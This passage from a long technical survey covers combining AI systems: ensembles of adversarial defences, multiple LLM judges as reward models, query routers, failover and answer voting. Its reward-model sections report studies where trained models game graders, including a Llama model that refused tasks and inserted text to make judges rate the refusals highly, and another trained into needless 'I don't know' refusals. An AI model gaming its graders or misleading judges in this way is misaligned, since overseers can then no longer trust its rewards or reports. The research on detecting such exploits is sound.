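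Attackers on image classifiers carry out the same kind of search deliberately, looking for changes to an image that are hard to see but cause a wrong label. Several research groups have tried to stop them by combining weak defences. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three such combinations, two of them designed so that their parts would complement each other. An attacker who adapted to the whole combination defeated all three with only small changes to the images. *ATHENA* (2020) proposes a much larger set of classifiers, each trained on a different transformation of the images, because two or three transformations were rarely effective against every kind of attack. He and colleagues' result shows that combining weak defences isn't enough, but leaves open whether a larger or more varied set could work. Any such set needs to be tested against attacks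 designed for the whole ensemble, not just for its individual members.

### Which errors training finds first

Developers now often replace the trained reward model with a *judge*, a general language model that they ask to grade answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict how training would exploit a judge. Before training, they measured how often the language model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, such as a lone bracket or a stock opening phrase, and how often the judge accepted each kind as correct. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step and called the result the *exposure*.

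Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first worthless answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that answer in only 6 of the 12. The small language model almost never produced such answers naturally, so the researchers first trained it to produce some.

Lyu and colleagues tested single judges, but the calculation extends to a portfolio. Suppose 2% of answers follow a worthless pattern, a judge accepts 60% of them, and each training step uses 256 answers. The pattern then earns a reward about 3.1 times per step. If a second judge must also accept, and independently accepts 60% of these answers, the figure falls to 1.8. Lyu and colleagues found that the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the number of such rewards per step, so with the second judge exploitation would take about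 1.7 times as long to begin. If both judges accept the pattern on the same problems, the second judge adds no delay.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy failed in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% failed in only one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude more broadly that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the language model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they review, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 76% to 72%. In another, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 86% to under 1%.

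### Judges from different model families

A portfolio of judges from different companies should share fewer errors than five copies of one network. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tried this on school maths. An evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the language model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training, even as the reward kept rising. The answers had become full of empty assurances that they must be right.

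Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators of different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the average corresponds to a probability of 31%, whereas an ordinary average of the probabilities would be 75%. The exploit still succeeded because most of the evaluators scored it highly.

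Exploits can transfer even to judges that played no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasons before it grades. Scores from the gold judge, a much larger model called gpt-oss-120b, kept rising too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama model was refusing the tasks and adding text that led judges to rate the refusals highly. The small judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so the two were likely to share some weakness. GPT-4.1 had no such connection, yet it also preferred the Llama model's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time.

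Part of the reason may be that judges make the same mistakes even on ordinary test data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced almost none. The task of grading may itself cause some of these shared errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied graders that check medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. A weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as a strong one, but they made almost the same kinds of mistake. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer didn't make, or gave credit for matching the general topic when the answer missed the specific point. The study didn't measure how often the two graders erred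 on the same answers, but their similar weaknesses make frequent overlap likely.

A rubric can also be a shared fault, like a faulty specification given to several teams of programmers. Even with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

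### When all the judges reject good answers

All three rules are meant to stop a language model from earning rewards it doesn't deserve. Judges can also all withhold rewards it does deserve. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure. A strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still named most of them correctly.

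A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it lost 85% and 95% of the category. Taking the minimum would be worse at the same thresholds, because any one judge could then reject a good answer. Models trained against a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved on new questions and lost almost none of these capitals. Another method avoided most of the loss without a judge by rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when they disagreed. These models refused only about a tenth of the former capitals and did about as well on new questions as models trained with an answer key.

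### Stronger graders and outside evidence

One better grader may help more than several similar ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against the weak grader, the share of new credits on medical criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. They counted a credit as wrong only if three leading models from different companies all rejected it. This panel never supplied rewards, so it worked as a monitor. Its scores levelled off while the weak grader's continued to rise, a sign that training should stop. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on such a panel alone.

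Developers can also retrain the reward models on the answers the language model has learned to produce. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation diminished with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) speeds up the search for errors by training a language model to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Because this method relies on disagreement, it can't find an answer that both overrate.

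Comparing the reward models' scores can't expose an error they all share, so some evidence has to come from elsewhere. When Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout long training, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Training reinforces an exploit less readily if the exploit earns nothing whenever the evaluator has the answer. The amount of outside evidence needed probably depends on how easy the exploit is to learn. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a perfectly reliable grader had to take over on every second training step to prevent a collapse, and even then the language model kept producing the exploit.

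## Routing each question to one of several language models

A router reads a question, sends it to one language model from a pool, and returns that model's answer, much as SATzilla's selector picks a solver for a formula. It has to choose before any model has answered, whereas reward models and judges score existing answers. Routing can improve answers because models fail on different questions, and it can lower costs because a cheap model answers many questions as well as an expensive one.

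### From a question to a model

Most routers have the same basic design, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe as a predictor followed by a selector. First, an *encoder*, usually a small language model, turns the question into a list of several hundred numbers called an *embedding*. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The predictor then uses the embedding to estimate each model's chance *p̂* of answering correctly, and the selector picks the model with the highest value of

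*U* = (1 − λ)*p̂* − λ*c*

Here *c* is the cost of calling the model, as a fraction of what the most expensive model would cost for that question, and λ sets how much weight the router gives to cost. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost.

The simplest predictor looks up similar past questions, as SUNNY does with constraint problems. Suppose that a pool has three models called Large, Coder and Small, that embeddings have only two numbers, and that someone asks for an SQL query to find duplicate rows in a table. The embedding of this question is (0.8, 0.3). The router has a record of five past questions:

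| Past question | Embedding | Distance | Large | Coder | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a loop in Python | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.10 | right | right | wrong |
| Sort names with SQL | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.14 | right | right | right |
| Explain a regular expression | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.20 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Name the capital of Peru | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.78 | right | wrong | right |
| Date a peace treaty | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.92 | right | wrong | wrong |

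A router that uses the three nearest questions estimates a 67% chance of success for Large, 100% for Coder and 33% for Small. If it ignores cost, it picks Coder, although Large has the best record overall. If the relative costs are 1 for Large, 0.6 for Coder and 0.05 for Small, the router still picks Coder at λ = 0.5, with a score of 0.20 against 0.14 for Small. At λ = 0.7 it picks Small, because the other two cost too much.

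The three neighbours show that the new question is about programming, but give little indication of whether it is hard. Three questions are also a very small sample for an estimate. Real routers use many more, and in one test Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours from about 300,000 past questions. An average over 750 questions is more reliable, but it mostly measures how good a model is at a broad kind of question.

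### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with pools of 9 to 112 models. Some methods train a classifier to predict each model's success, some learn to rank the models, and some use the nearest-neighbour lookup described above. When cost was ignored, the five best methods were on average only 0.22 percentage points apart. Nearest-neighbour lookup came second, 0.06 points behind the first. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

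The single best model scored between 11.4 and 37.2 points below the oracle. These ranges imply that the best router gained at most 0.8 points over the single best model on one benchmark and at least 7.8 points on another. Routing can therefore help a lot with some pools, but the choice among the leading methods matters little.

Lu and colleagues attribute the gap between router and oracle to routers learning which models are generally better rather than which model will be right on a given question. They separately analyzed hard questions, defined as those that at most three models answered correctly, or at most 30% of the models in larger pools. These questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On them, the routers still picked the generally strongest models about as often as usual, even though correct answers were spread much more evenly across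 the pool. Pairs of routers picked different models on up to 70% of questions but scored almost the same, because each was right where the other was wrong about equally often.

Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371, used a larger encoder, and trained the encoder along with the router. Together these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of only 1.24 points, which left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup, which requires no training, matched their average accuracy when it used the extra data and the larger encoder.

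It may be that the question doesn't contain the information a router needs. Suppose two models are each right on half of all questions, always on opposite halves, and nothing in the wording shows which half a question belongs to. The oracle then scores 100% and every router scores 50%. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate the gain an oracle could make from the gain that is possible with only the information available before any model answers. If *Z* is that information, no router can exceed

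E[ max over *m* of P(model *m* is right | *Z*) ]

Lu and colleagues tested routers with eight small models on four benchmarks, and their best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle's lead over the single best model. They point out that a better method might recover more by finding a signal that the tested ones missed. They suggest giving routers more information, such as the first part of each model's attempt.

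A simple table that matches types of question to models may capture much of what a router can achieve. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 recent models 294 questions of seven types, such as maths, coding and tool use, in Korean, English and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a question as correct only if both answers were right. The single best model missed 29 questions that some other model got right. Assigning one fixed model to each type of task recovered 21 of the 29, and choosing by language as well recovered two more. With the table that Lee adopted, the models answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 using the single best model. Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

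### Commercial routers against a coin toss

Several companies sell routing as a service. One of them, OpenRouter, offers many providers' models through one connection. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its router along with several published methods. The best of the published methods was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the single best model in the pool, or equally accurate at 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. It chose from its own list of models, which users couldn't change, so its accuracy depended on which models were on the list as well as how well it chose among them.

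*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. It compared each router with a weighted coin toss between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the more expensive Claude Opus 5, at the same total cost. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per thousand questions and gets 60% right, and an expensive one costs $41 and gets 76% right. A fair coin toss between them costs $21 and gets 68% right, so a router that costs $21 has to beat 68% to be worth using.

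No commercial router beat the coin toss, even when the coin toss could use only models that the router also had. In 13 of the 14 settings, the router did significantly worse than the coin toss, by up to 10.5 points. The exception was a router fitted to the researchers' own training data, which was 1 point behind, within the margin of error.

Part of the trouble is that routers have too many models to choose from. Wang and colleagues found that a router that sends harder questions to stronger models came close to its best possible accuracy with two or three well-chosen models. Adding more mostly gives the router more chances to choose badly, as extra solvers did in SATzilla.

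Another cause is the way researchers score routers, which is by accuracy for a given cost. Wang and colleagues use a standard model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

σ(θ − *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *d*))

A strong model with ability θ = 2 and a weak one with θ = 0 answer 73% and 27% of questions correctly at difficulty 1, so paying for the strong model gains 46 points. At difficulty 5 they answer 4.7% and 0.7% correctly, and the gain is only 4 points. A router that maximises accuracy for its cost therefore gains little by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. It can also save money by using the strong model for questions with short answers, which cost less to generate. In one comparison, sending the strong model the 20% of questions with the shortest expected answers scored only 1.6 points less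 than sending it the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price.

This is a sensible way to maximize correct answers on a fixed budget, but not if the hard questions are what matter. Wang and colleagues built a two-model router that does send harder questions to the stronger model, and it did no better than the coin toss either. Their explanation is that a router can add little to a well-chosen pair of models.

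Routers may also do worse on questions unlike their training data. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that none of the routers tested on unfamiliar data did better than the single best model when cost didn't matter.

### How much of the oracle gap is luck

Some of the oracle's lead comes from chance, so the lead overstates what better routing could achieve. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Even with the random element set to zero, Lee's models got a different score on 5.37% of model-question pairs in the second run.

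Let *p*_*m* be the chance that model *m* answers a particular question correctly. A router that commits to one model can do no better than the highest of these chances:

*R* = max(*p*₁, …, *p*_*n*)

A system that calls every model once and has a perfect checker succeeds if any answer is right. If the models' answers are independent, the probability of this is

*U* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_*n*)

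Suppose three models independently have 60%, 50% and 20% chances of answering a question correctly. Then *R*, the best single model's chance, is 60%, and *U*, the chance that at least one model is correct, is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 84%. On a benchmark that records one answer per model, an oracle that can pick any correct answer will succeed on this question 84% of the time. A router that knew all three chances exactly would succeed only 60% of the time. Gaining the other 24 points requires calling all three models and being able to check their answers.

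The difference can be much larger. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with ten models that each have a 10% chance of success. The oracle succeeds 65% of the time, while no router can exceed 10%. At least one of ten attempts by any single model would also succeed 65% of the time, so in this case the oracle's lead does not come from differences between models.

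The formula for *U* assumes that the models succeed or fail independently, as do the calculations for programs that vote. Chen proves that without this assumption, the models' separate chances of success only narrow *U* to a range, from the largest of those chances to their sum, or to 100% if the sum is higher. If two models are each right half the time, at least one of them may be right on anywhere from 50% to 100% of attempts.

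In a follow-up, Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, measured both quantities with two strong reasoning models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, and an older model without special training in reasoning, Llama 70B. Each model answered 500 competition maths problems 30 times:

| Strategy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B, one call | 76.2% |
| Nemotron Nano, one call | 96.1% |
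| The best model for each problem, one call (*R*) | 97.4% |
| All three models, one call each, with a perfect checker (*U*) | 98.0% |
| Nemotron Nano, three calls, with a perfect checker | 98.0% |
| Llama 70B, 30 calls, with a perfect checker | 91.0% |

A perfect router would therefore score about 1.3 points higher than the single best model, and calling all three models would add another 0.6. Even the 1.3 is probably a little high, because Chen used the same 30 answers to pick the best model for each problem and to score it, which favours models that got lucky. An oracle based on one answer per model would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer the benchmark recorded.

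Lu and colleagues also checked how much luck inflated the oracle's score, and found a much smaller effect. They had nine models answer each of 5,000 questions ten times, and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router, which scored 68.4%.

This is good evidence that some models are better than others on particular questions, though the remaining 13.3 points overstate what a router could gain. The majority rule counts a model that is right six times in ten as always right, but a router that picks that model will succeed only 60% of the time. Lu and colleagues also did not apply the majority rule to the router's score. Doing so might have raised the score, since the router's preferred models would benefit from the same rounding.

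The two results differ mainly because the studies used different pools of models and different questions. Two of Chen's three models already solved 96% of the problems, so no router could have added more than 4 points. Lu and colleagues' pool ranged from a model with about 4 billion parameters to much larger ones, and their questions came from 57 datasets. About two-thirds of the test questions were on reading comprehension and general knowledge, where the best router was 15.6 points below the oracle, compared with 6.5 in maths. Graders often score reading and general knowledge answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer. Some of the lasting differences between models may therefore be in phrasing rather than knowledge.

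*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate between these two. It uses ten answers per question from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, and corrects for the luck in picking the model with the best record on each question. For example, if all 21 models have a 50% chance of getting a question right, the luckiest will on average get about 79% of its ten answers right, although no choice of model can do better than 50%. After the correction, a perfect router would score 88.8% on average, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. Without the correction, estimates of a perfect router's accuracy were up to 8.7% too high.

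Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, which develops routers, and the models in the paper date from before 2026. The paper's larger headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, also assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing. But a gap of about 6 points after the correction suggests that Chen's small figure doesn't hold for every task.

### Trying again or switching models

A system that can check answers can respond to a failure by asking the same model again or by asking a different one. For the question above with chances of 60%, 50% and 20%, three independent attempts by the best model succeed 94% of the time, compared with 84% for calling each model once. Repeating the best model for a given question is never worse than spreading the calls, but a system seldom knows which model that is. If it repeats a model that has no chance of answering the question, the extra attempts are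 useless.

Another attempt, like restarting a logic solver, helps after bad luck but not when the problem is too hard for the method. Chen's table shows both cases. Three attempts by Nemotron Nano matched one call to each of the three models, and Nano needed about a fifth of Super's running time for the same number of answers. Thirty attempts by Llama 70B did worse than one attempt by Nano.

Some models nearly always give the same answer when asked a question again. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a Qwen model answered difficult science questions five times each, and all five answers matched in 87.5% of cases. Choosing perfectly among the five answers would have added only 3 points. When a language model did the choosing, it corrected 5 of the 18 wrong first answers that could be corrected this way, but replaced 15 correct first answers with wrong ones.

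In a programming experiment, switching to a larger model did better than retrying the smaller one. Chen (2026), in *Resample or Reroute?*, tested two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. When the smaller model's program failed the visible tests, asking the larger model gained 2.9 points more than asking the smaller one again (95% interval 0.9 to 5.2). Both options used one extra call, but a call to the larger model normally costs more. Chen also tried two methods that used the record of the first attempt to choose between the options, but neither beat always switching.

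None of these rules helps when the checker misses the failure. Some of the larger model's programs passed the visible tests but failed a fuller set that the system had no access to. The smaller model could have recovered about 2.6 points on those tasks, but the system had already accepted the larger model's incorrect programs.

### Outages and withdrawn models

Some failures are much easier to detect than a wrong answer. If a provider's servers are down or overloaded, a request returns an error code or no reply at all, and the system needs no checker to know that it has to try something else. Switching automatically to another provider is called *failover*. It usually works like this:

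1. The system sends the request with a time limit.
2. If it gets an error or no reply, it waits briefly and tries again, with a longer wait after each failure.
3. After a few failures it sends the request to the next provider on a list.
4. If a provider keeps failing, the system skips it for a while and sends an occasional test request to find out whether it has recovered.

Retries deal with most brief faults. Lee retried failed requests up to three times, and only 3 of 8,232 still failed. All three involved the same Korean coding question, so something about that question may have caused the failures. Retrying can do harm if the model is acting as an agent. When a request to place an order times out, the order may already have gone through, and a retry could place it twice.

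The backup can be the same model at another provider or a different model. Using the same model should keep answers much the same, but a fault in the model itself will affect both copies. A different model avoids that, though it may need different instructions or fail on tasks that the first one could do.

Providers also withdraw models permanently, often to replace them with newer ones. Requests to a withdrawn model return an error, so failover works at first, but the router then has no record of how the replacement performs. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes a router that can use new models without retraining. It represents each model by how well it answers a set of test questions, so adding a model requires only running it on that set. The method gave a good balance of quality and cost with more than 30 models that were not used to train the router.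 The same test set can also help when a provider changes a model without changing its name, which causes no error but may make the router's predictions wrong.

Two providers can also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file its software uses to detect bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which then crashed on servers across the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Someone using one chatbot as the backup for the other could have lost access to both, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had built their models separately.

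Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a service they share, they are down together for almost 9 hours a year.

The shared part may also be the failover system itself. A gateway that connects to many providers protects against the failure of any one of them, but if the gateway goes down, none of them can be reached through it. The backup can also become overloaded if many of the failed provider's customers switch to it at once. An openly available model on the user's own computers avoids both problems, and it can be much weaker than the main model if it only has to keep essential work going.

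## Combining answers from several language models

A router has to commit to one model before any model has answered. A system can instead ask several models and combine their answers, which costs more but allows it to compare them. IBM's Watson, one of Dietterich's examples of a portfolio, combined answers before large language models existed, to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*

### Watson

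*Jeopardy!* penalises wrong answers, so a contestant has to know when to stay silent. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe a system with more than 100 techniques for analysing a question, finding possible answers and scoring them. It works roughly like this:

1. Several search engines and databases propose a few hundred candidate answers.
2. Quick tests reduce these to about 100.
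3. More than 50 scorers rate each remaining candidate on evidence such as wording, dates, geography and the reliability of the source.
4. Watson merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores.
5. A model trained on old questions with known answers turns each candidate's scores into a confidence. Watson answers only if the highest confidence is high enough.

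One clue asks who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Two scorers that compare wording rate Ford and Nixon almost equally. A third, which analyses grammar, rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Another clue asks for the country with which Chile has its longest border. Simple search scores are higher for Bolivia because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile, but geographical evidence and a more careful reading of the sources support Argentina, the correct answer. Watson's model is trained to weight each kind of evidence, with different versions for different types of question.

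By 2010 Watson could answer 70% of *Jeopardy!* questions and get about 85% of those right, which means that out of 100 questions it got about 60 right and 10 wrong and left 30 unanswered. In 2011 it beat the show's highest-ranked champions on television, as HPCwire's *David Ferucci* recounts. But its learned method of weighing evidence was particularly suited to *Jeopardy!*. On questions from a research competition, its accuracy rose from 51% to 67% after the team adapted it, which included retraining the final ranking on the new questions.

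Watson's accuracy was also limited to about 85%, because the correct answer was among its top 250 candidates for only that share of questions, and the scorers could only choose from those candidates.

### Voting, weighting and rewriting

Most systems that combine language models use simpler rules than Watson's. A vote for the most common answer can be right even when most of the models are wrong, provided that their wrong answers differ. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) asked five models what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two models gave the correct $53,892.27, which would win a vote because the other three each gave a different answer ($53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45).

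A weighted vote gives better models more say. If a question has two possible answers and the models err independently, the best weight for a model that is right with probability *p* is

*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outvote the stronger one, but three that agree can. Estimating the weights requires questions with known answers. The formula also gives too much weight to agreement between models that share errors.

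The third option is to have a language model read all the answers and write a final one, which researchers call *fusion* or *mixture-of-agents*. Unlike either kind of vote, fusion can be right even when every member is wrong, for example by taking the method from one answer and the arithmetic from another. It can also replace a good answer with a bad one. Chen cites earlier work in which fusing several answers from the single best model often did better than fusing answers from different models.

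Choosing the most common answer may work better than asking a model to pick the best one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) drew eight answers to each question from a small model. Returning the most common answer was 5 to 17 percentage points more accurate than having the same model pick the best from the same eight. None of the seven methods the paper tested did better than repeated sampling and counting with the same amount of compute. Its models had at most 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might be better at picking answers.

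### When wrong models agree

A vote can outvote scattered errors, like the three wrong bank balances, but not errors that coincide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors coincide in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

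Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed what random picking would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But this agreement harms a vote just as much whatever its cause.

Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate pairs did too, even after controlling for company and other shared features. The size of these differences varied by leaderboard. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 percentage points more often, while sharing a company added 2 points. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added about 7 points, and one standard deviation of accuracy added little more than 1. If this link between accuracy and shared errors persists, a vote among the strongest models will correct a smaller share of their remaining errors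 as models improve.

The effect on an actual vote is visible in Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The benchmark includes 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 15 models answered all of them:

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the single best | 90.5% |
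| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote did much better than a typical member but worse than each of the four best. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose, for example, that six of the 15 models are right and nine are wrong. The right answer wins by six votes to three if the nine split evenly over the three wrong options, but loses by eight votes to six if eight of them choose the same one.

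Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised rule for combining them can recover that knowledge. The 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). And although one equal vote among 15 very unequal models failed, a weighted vote or a vote among the best few might still work.

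Chen tested how much coverage depends on the format by asking 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model was right on every question when options were given, but every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%) when they were removed. A panel of five language models graded the free answers, so some of those ten failures may be grading mistakes, but the change is large. High coverage on a multiple-choice test can come from lucky guesses, which no method of combining answers can identify.

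### How a vote loses to its best member

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the models' errors are independent. When a strong model and two weaker ones vote on yes-or-no questions, the result differs from the strong model's answer only when both weaker models disagree with it. The vote then gains a correct answer if the strong model was wrong and loses one if it was right. The vote's accuracy is therefore the strong model's accuracy plus the share of questions gained minus the share lost.

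| Accuracy of the three models | Rescued | Damaged | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 70%, all independent | 4.9% | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| The same, but the weaker two fail together on 20% of questions | 6.0% | 18.0% | 78.0% |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, all independent | 14.7% | 6.3% | 78.4% |

In the first row, the strong model is wrong on 10% of questions and the other two are both right on 49%, so the vote corrects a wrong answer on 4.9% of questions. The strong model is right on 90% and the other two are both wrong on 9%, so the vote replaces a right answer with a wrong one on 8.1%. The second row still assumes that the strong model's errors are independent of the other two models' errors. Voting helps only in the third row, where all the models are equally accurate.

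The models from the Colombian test show how much the accuracy of a vote depends on which models are combined. If errors were independent and wrong models always gave the same wrong answer, a vote among Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B (66% accurate) and Command R (58%) would be right about 81% of the time. Replacing Llama and Command R with Claude Opus 4.5 (87%) and GPT-5.4 (86%) would raise that to about 96%. Real errors are not independent, so the 96% figure is too high.

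In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30 on three benchmarks. A majority vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Voting lost a correct answer from the best member about three to four times as often as it corrected a wrong one. The 0.61% figure is somewhat harsh, because Kim counted a vote as right only if at least two models were right, even when the two wrong models had given different answers.

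These comparisons also assume that the user already knows which member is best. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won more often, but still in only 16%, 13% and 3% of groups. In Chen's tests, a vote of three models scored on average 10 points below its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix.

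### Mixtures that beat one model

Most of those groups combined models of very unequal quality. Mixing helped when Chen chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Chen compared three answers from the single best model with one answer from each of three different models. Across 60 ways of splitting the questions, the mixed group always scored higher, by 1 to 5 points and by 2.7 on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from different models. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Both sides used the same number of answers, but their costs may have differed because models are priced differently.

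*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the cost. Its method, ModelSwitch, asks one model the same question several times and moves on to another model only if the answers disagree. On six datasets this did better than sampling and voting with a single model, and it cost less because easy questions never reached a second model. The method depends on a model giving inconsistent answers when it is wrong. If a model repeats the same mistake every time, as some do, ModelSwitch accepts the wrong answer without consulting another model.

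Such repeated mistakes seem common when models interpret images. *Diversity Matters* reports that asking one vision-language model to guess several times barely helps, because a model that misreads an image once usually misreads it on every try. Asking different models helps more, but weaker ones can again outvote a stronger one. The paper proposes measuring how confident each model is and returning the most confident model's answer. This is closer to Watson's approach than to a vote, and it works only if a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

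The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. Chen's mixture had members of similar quality, and ModelSwitch used a second model only where the first model's answer seemed uncertain. Both studies also compared mixing models with taking repeated answers from one model, which tend to contain the same errors. In the Colombian test, every model voted on every question, and all votes had equal weight regardless of the model's quality.

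### Whether diversity predicts the gain

If mixing models helps when their errors differ, it would be useful to measure diversity beforehand and choose the members accordingly. A simple measure is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, but weak models score highly on it. Two independent models with 90% accuracy score 19%, and two with 60% accuracy score 64%. In Kim's data, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the members' average error rate, so a designer could learn almost nothing from it except how weak the models were.

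Measured this way, diversity even appears to do harm. The correlations below are between a group's diversity and its vote's gain over the best member:

| Benchmark | Without allowing for accuracy | Allowing for best and average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | −0.68 | +0.32 |
| Common misconceptions | −0.57 | +0.24 |
| Combining facts from documents | −0.43 | +0.01 |

Among groups of similar accuracy, then, more diverse ones did gain more from voting on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. But some of this connection is plain arithmetic. For three models, let *B* be the best member's accuracy, *D* the average share of questions on which a pair of members both fail, and *F* the share on which all three fail. The vote's gain over the best member is exactly

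*G* = 1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*

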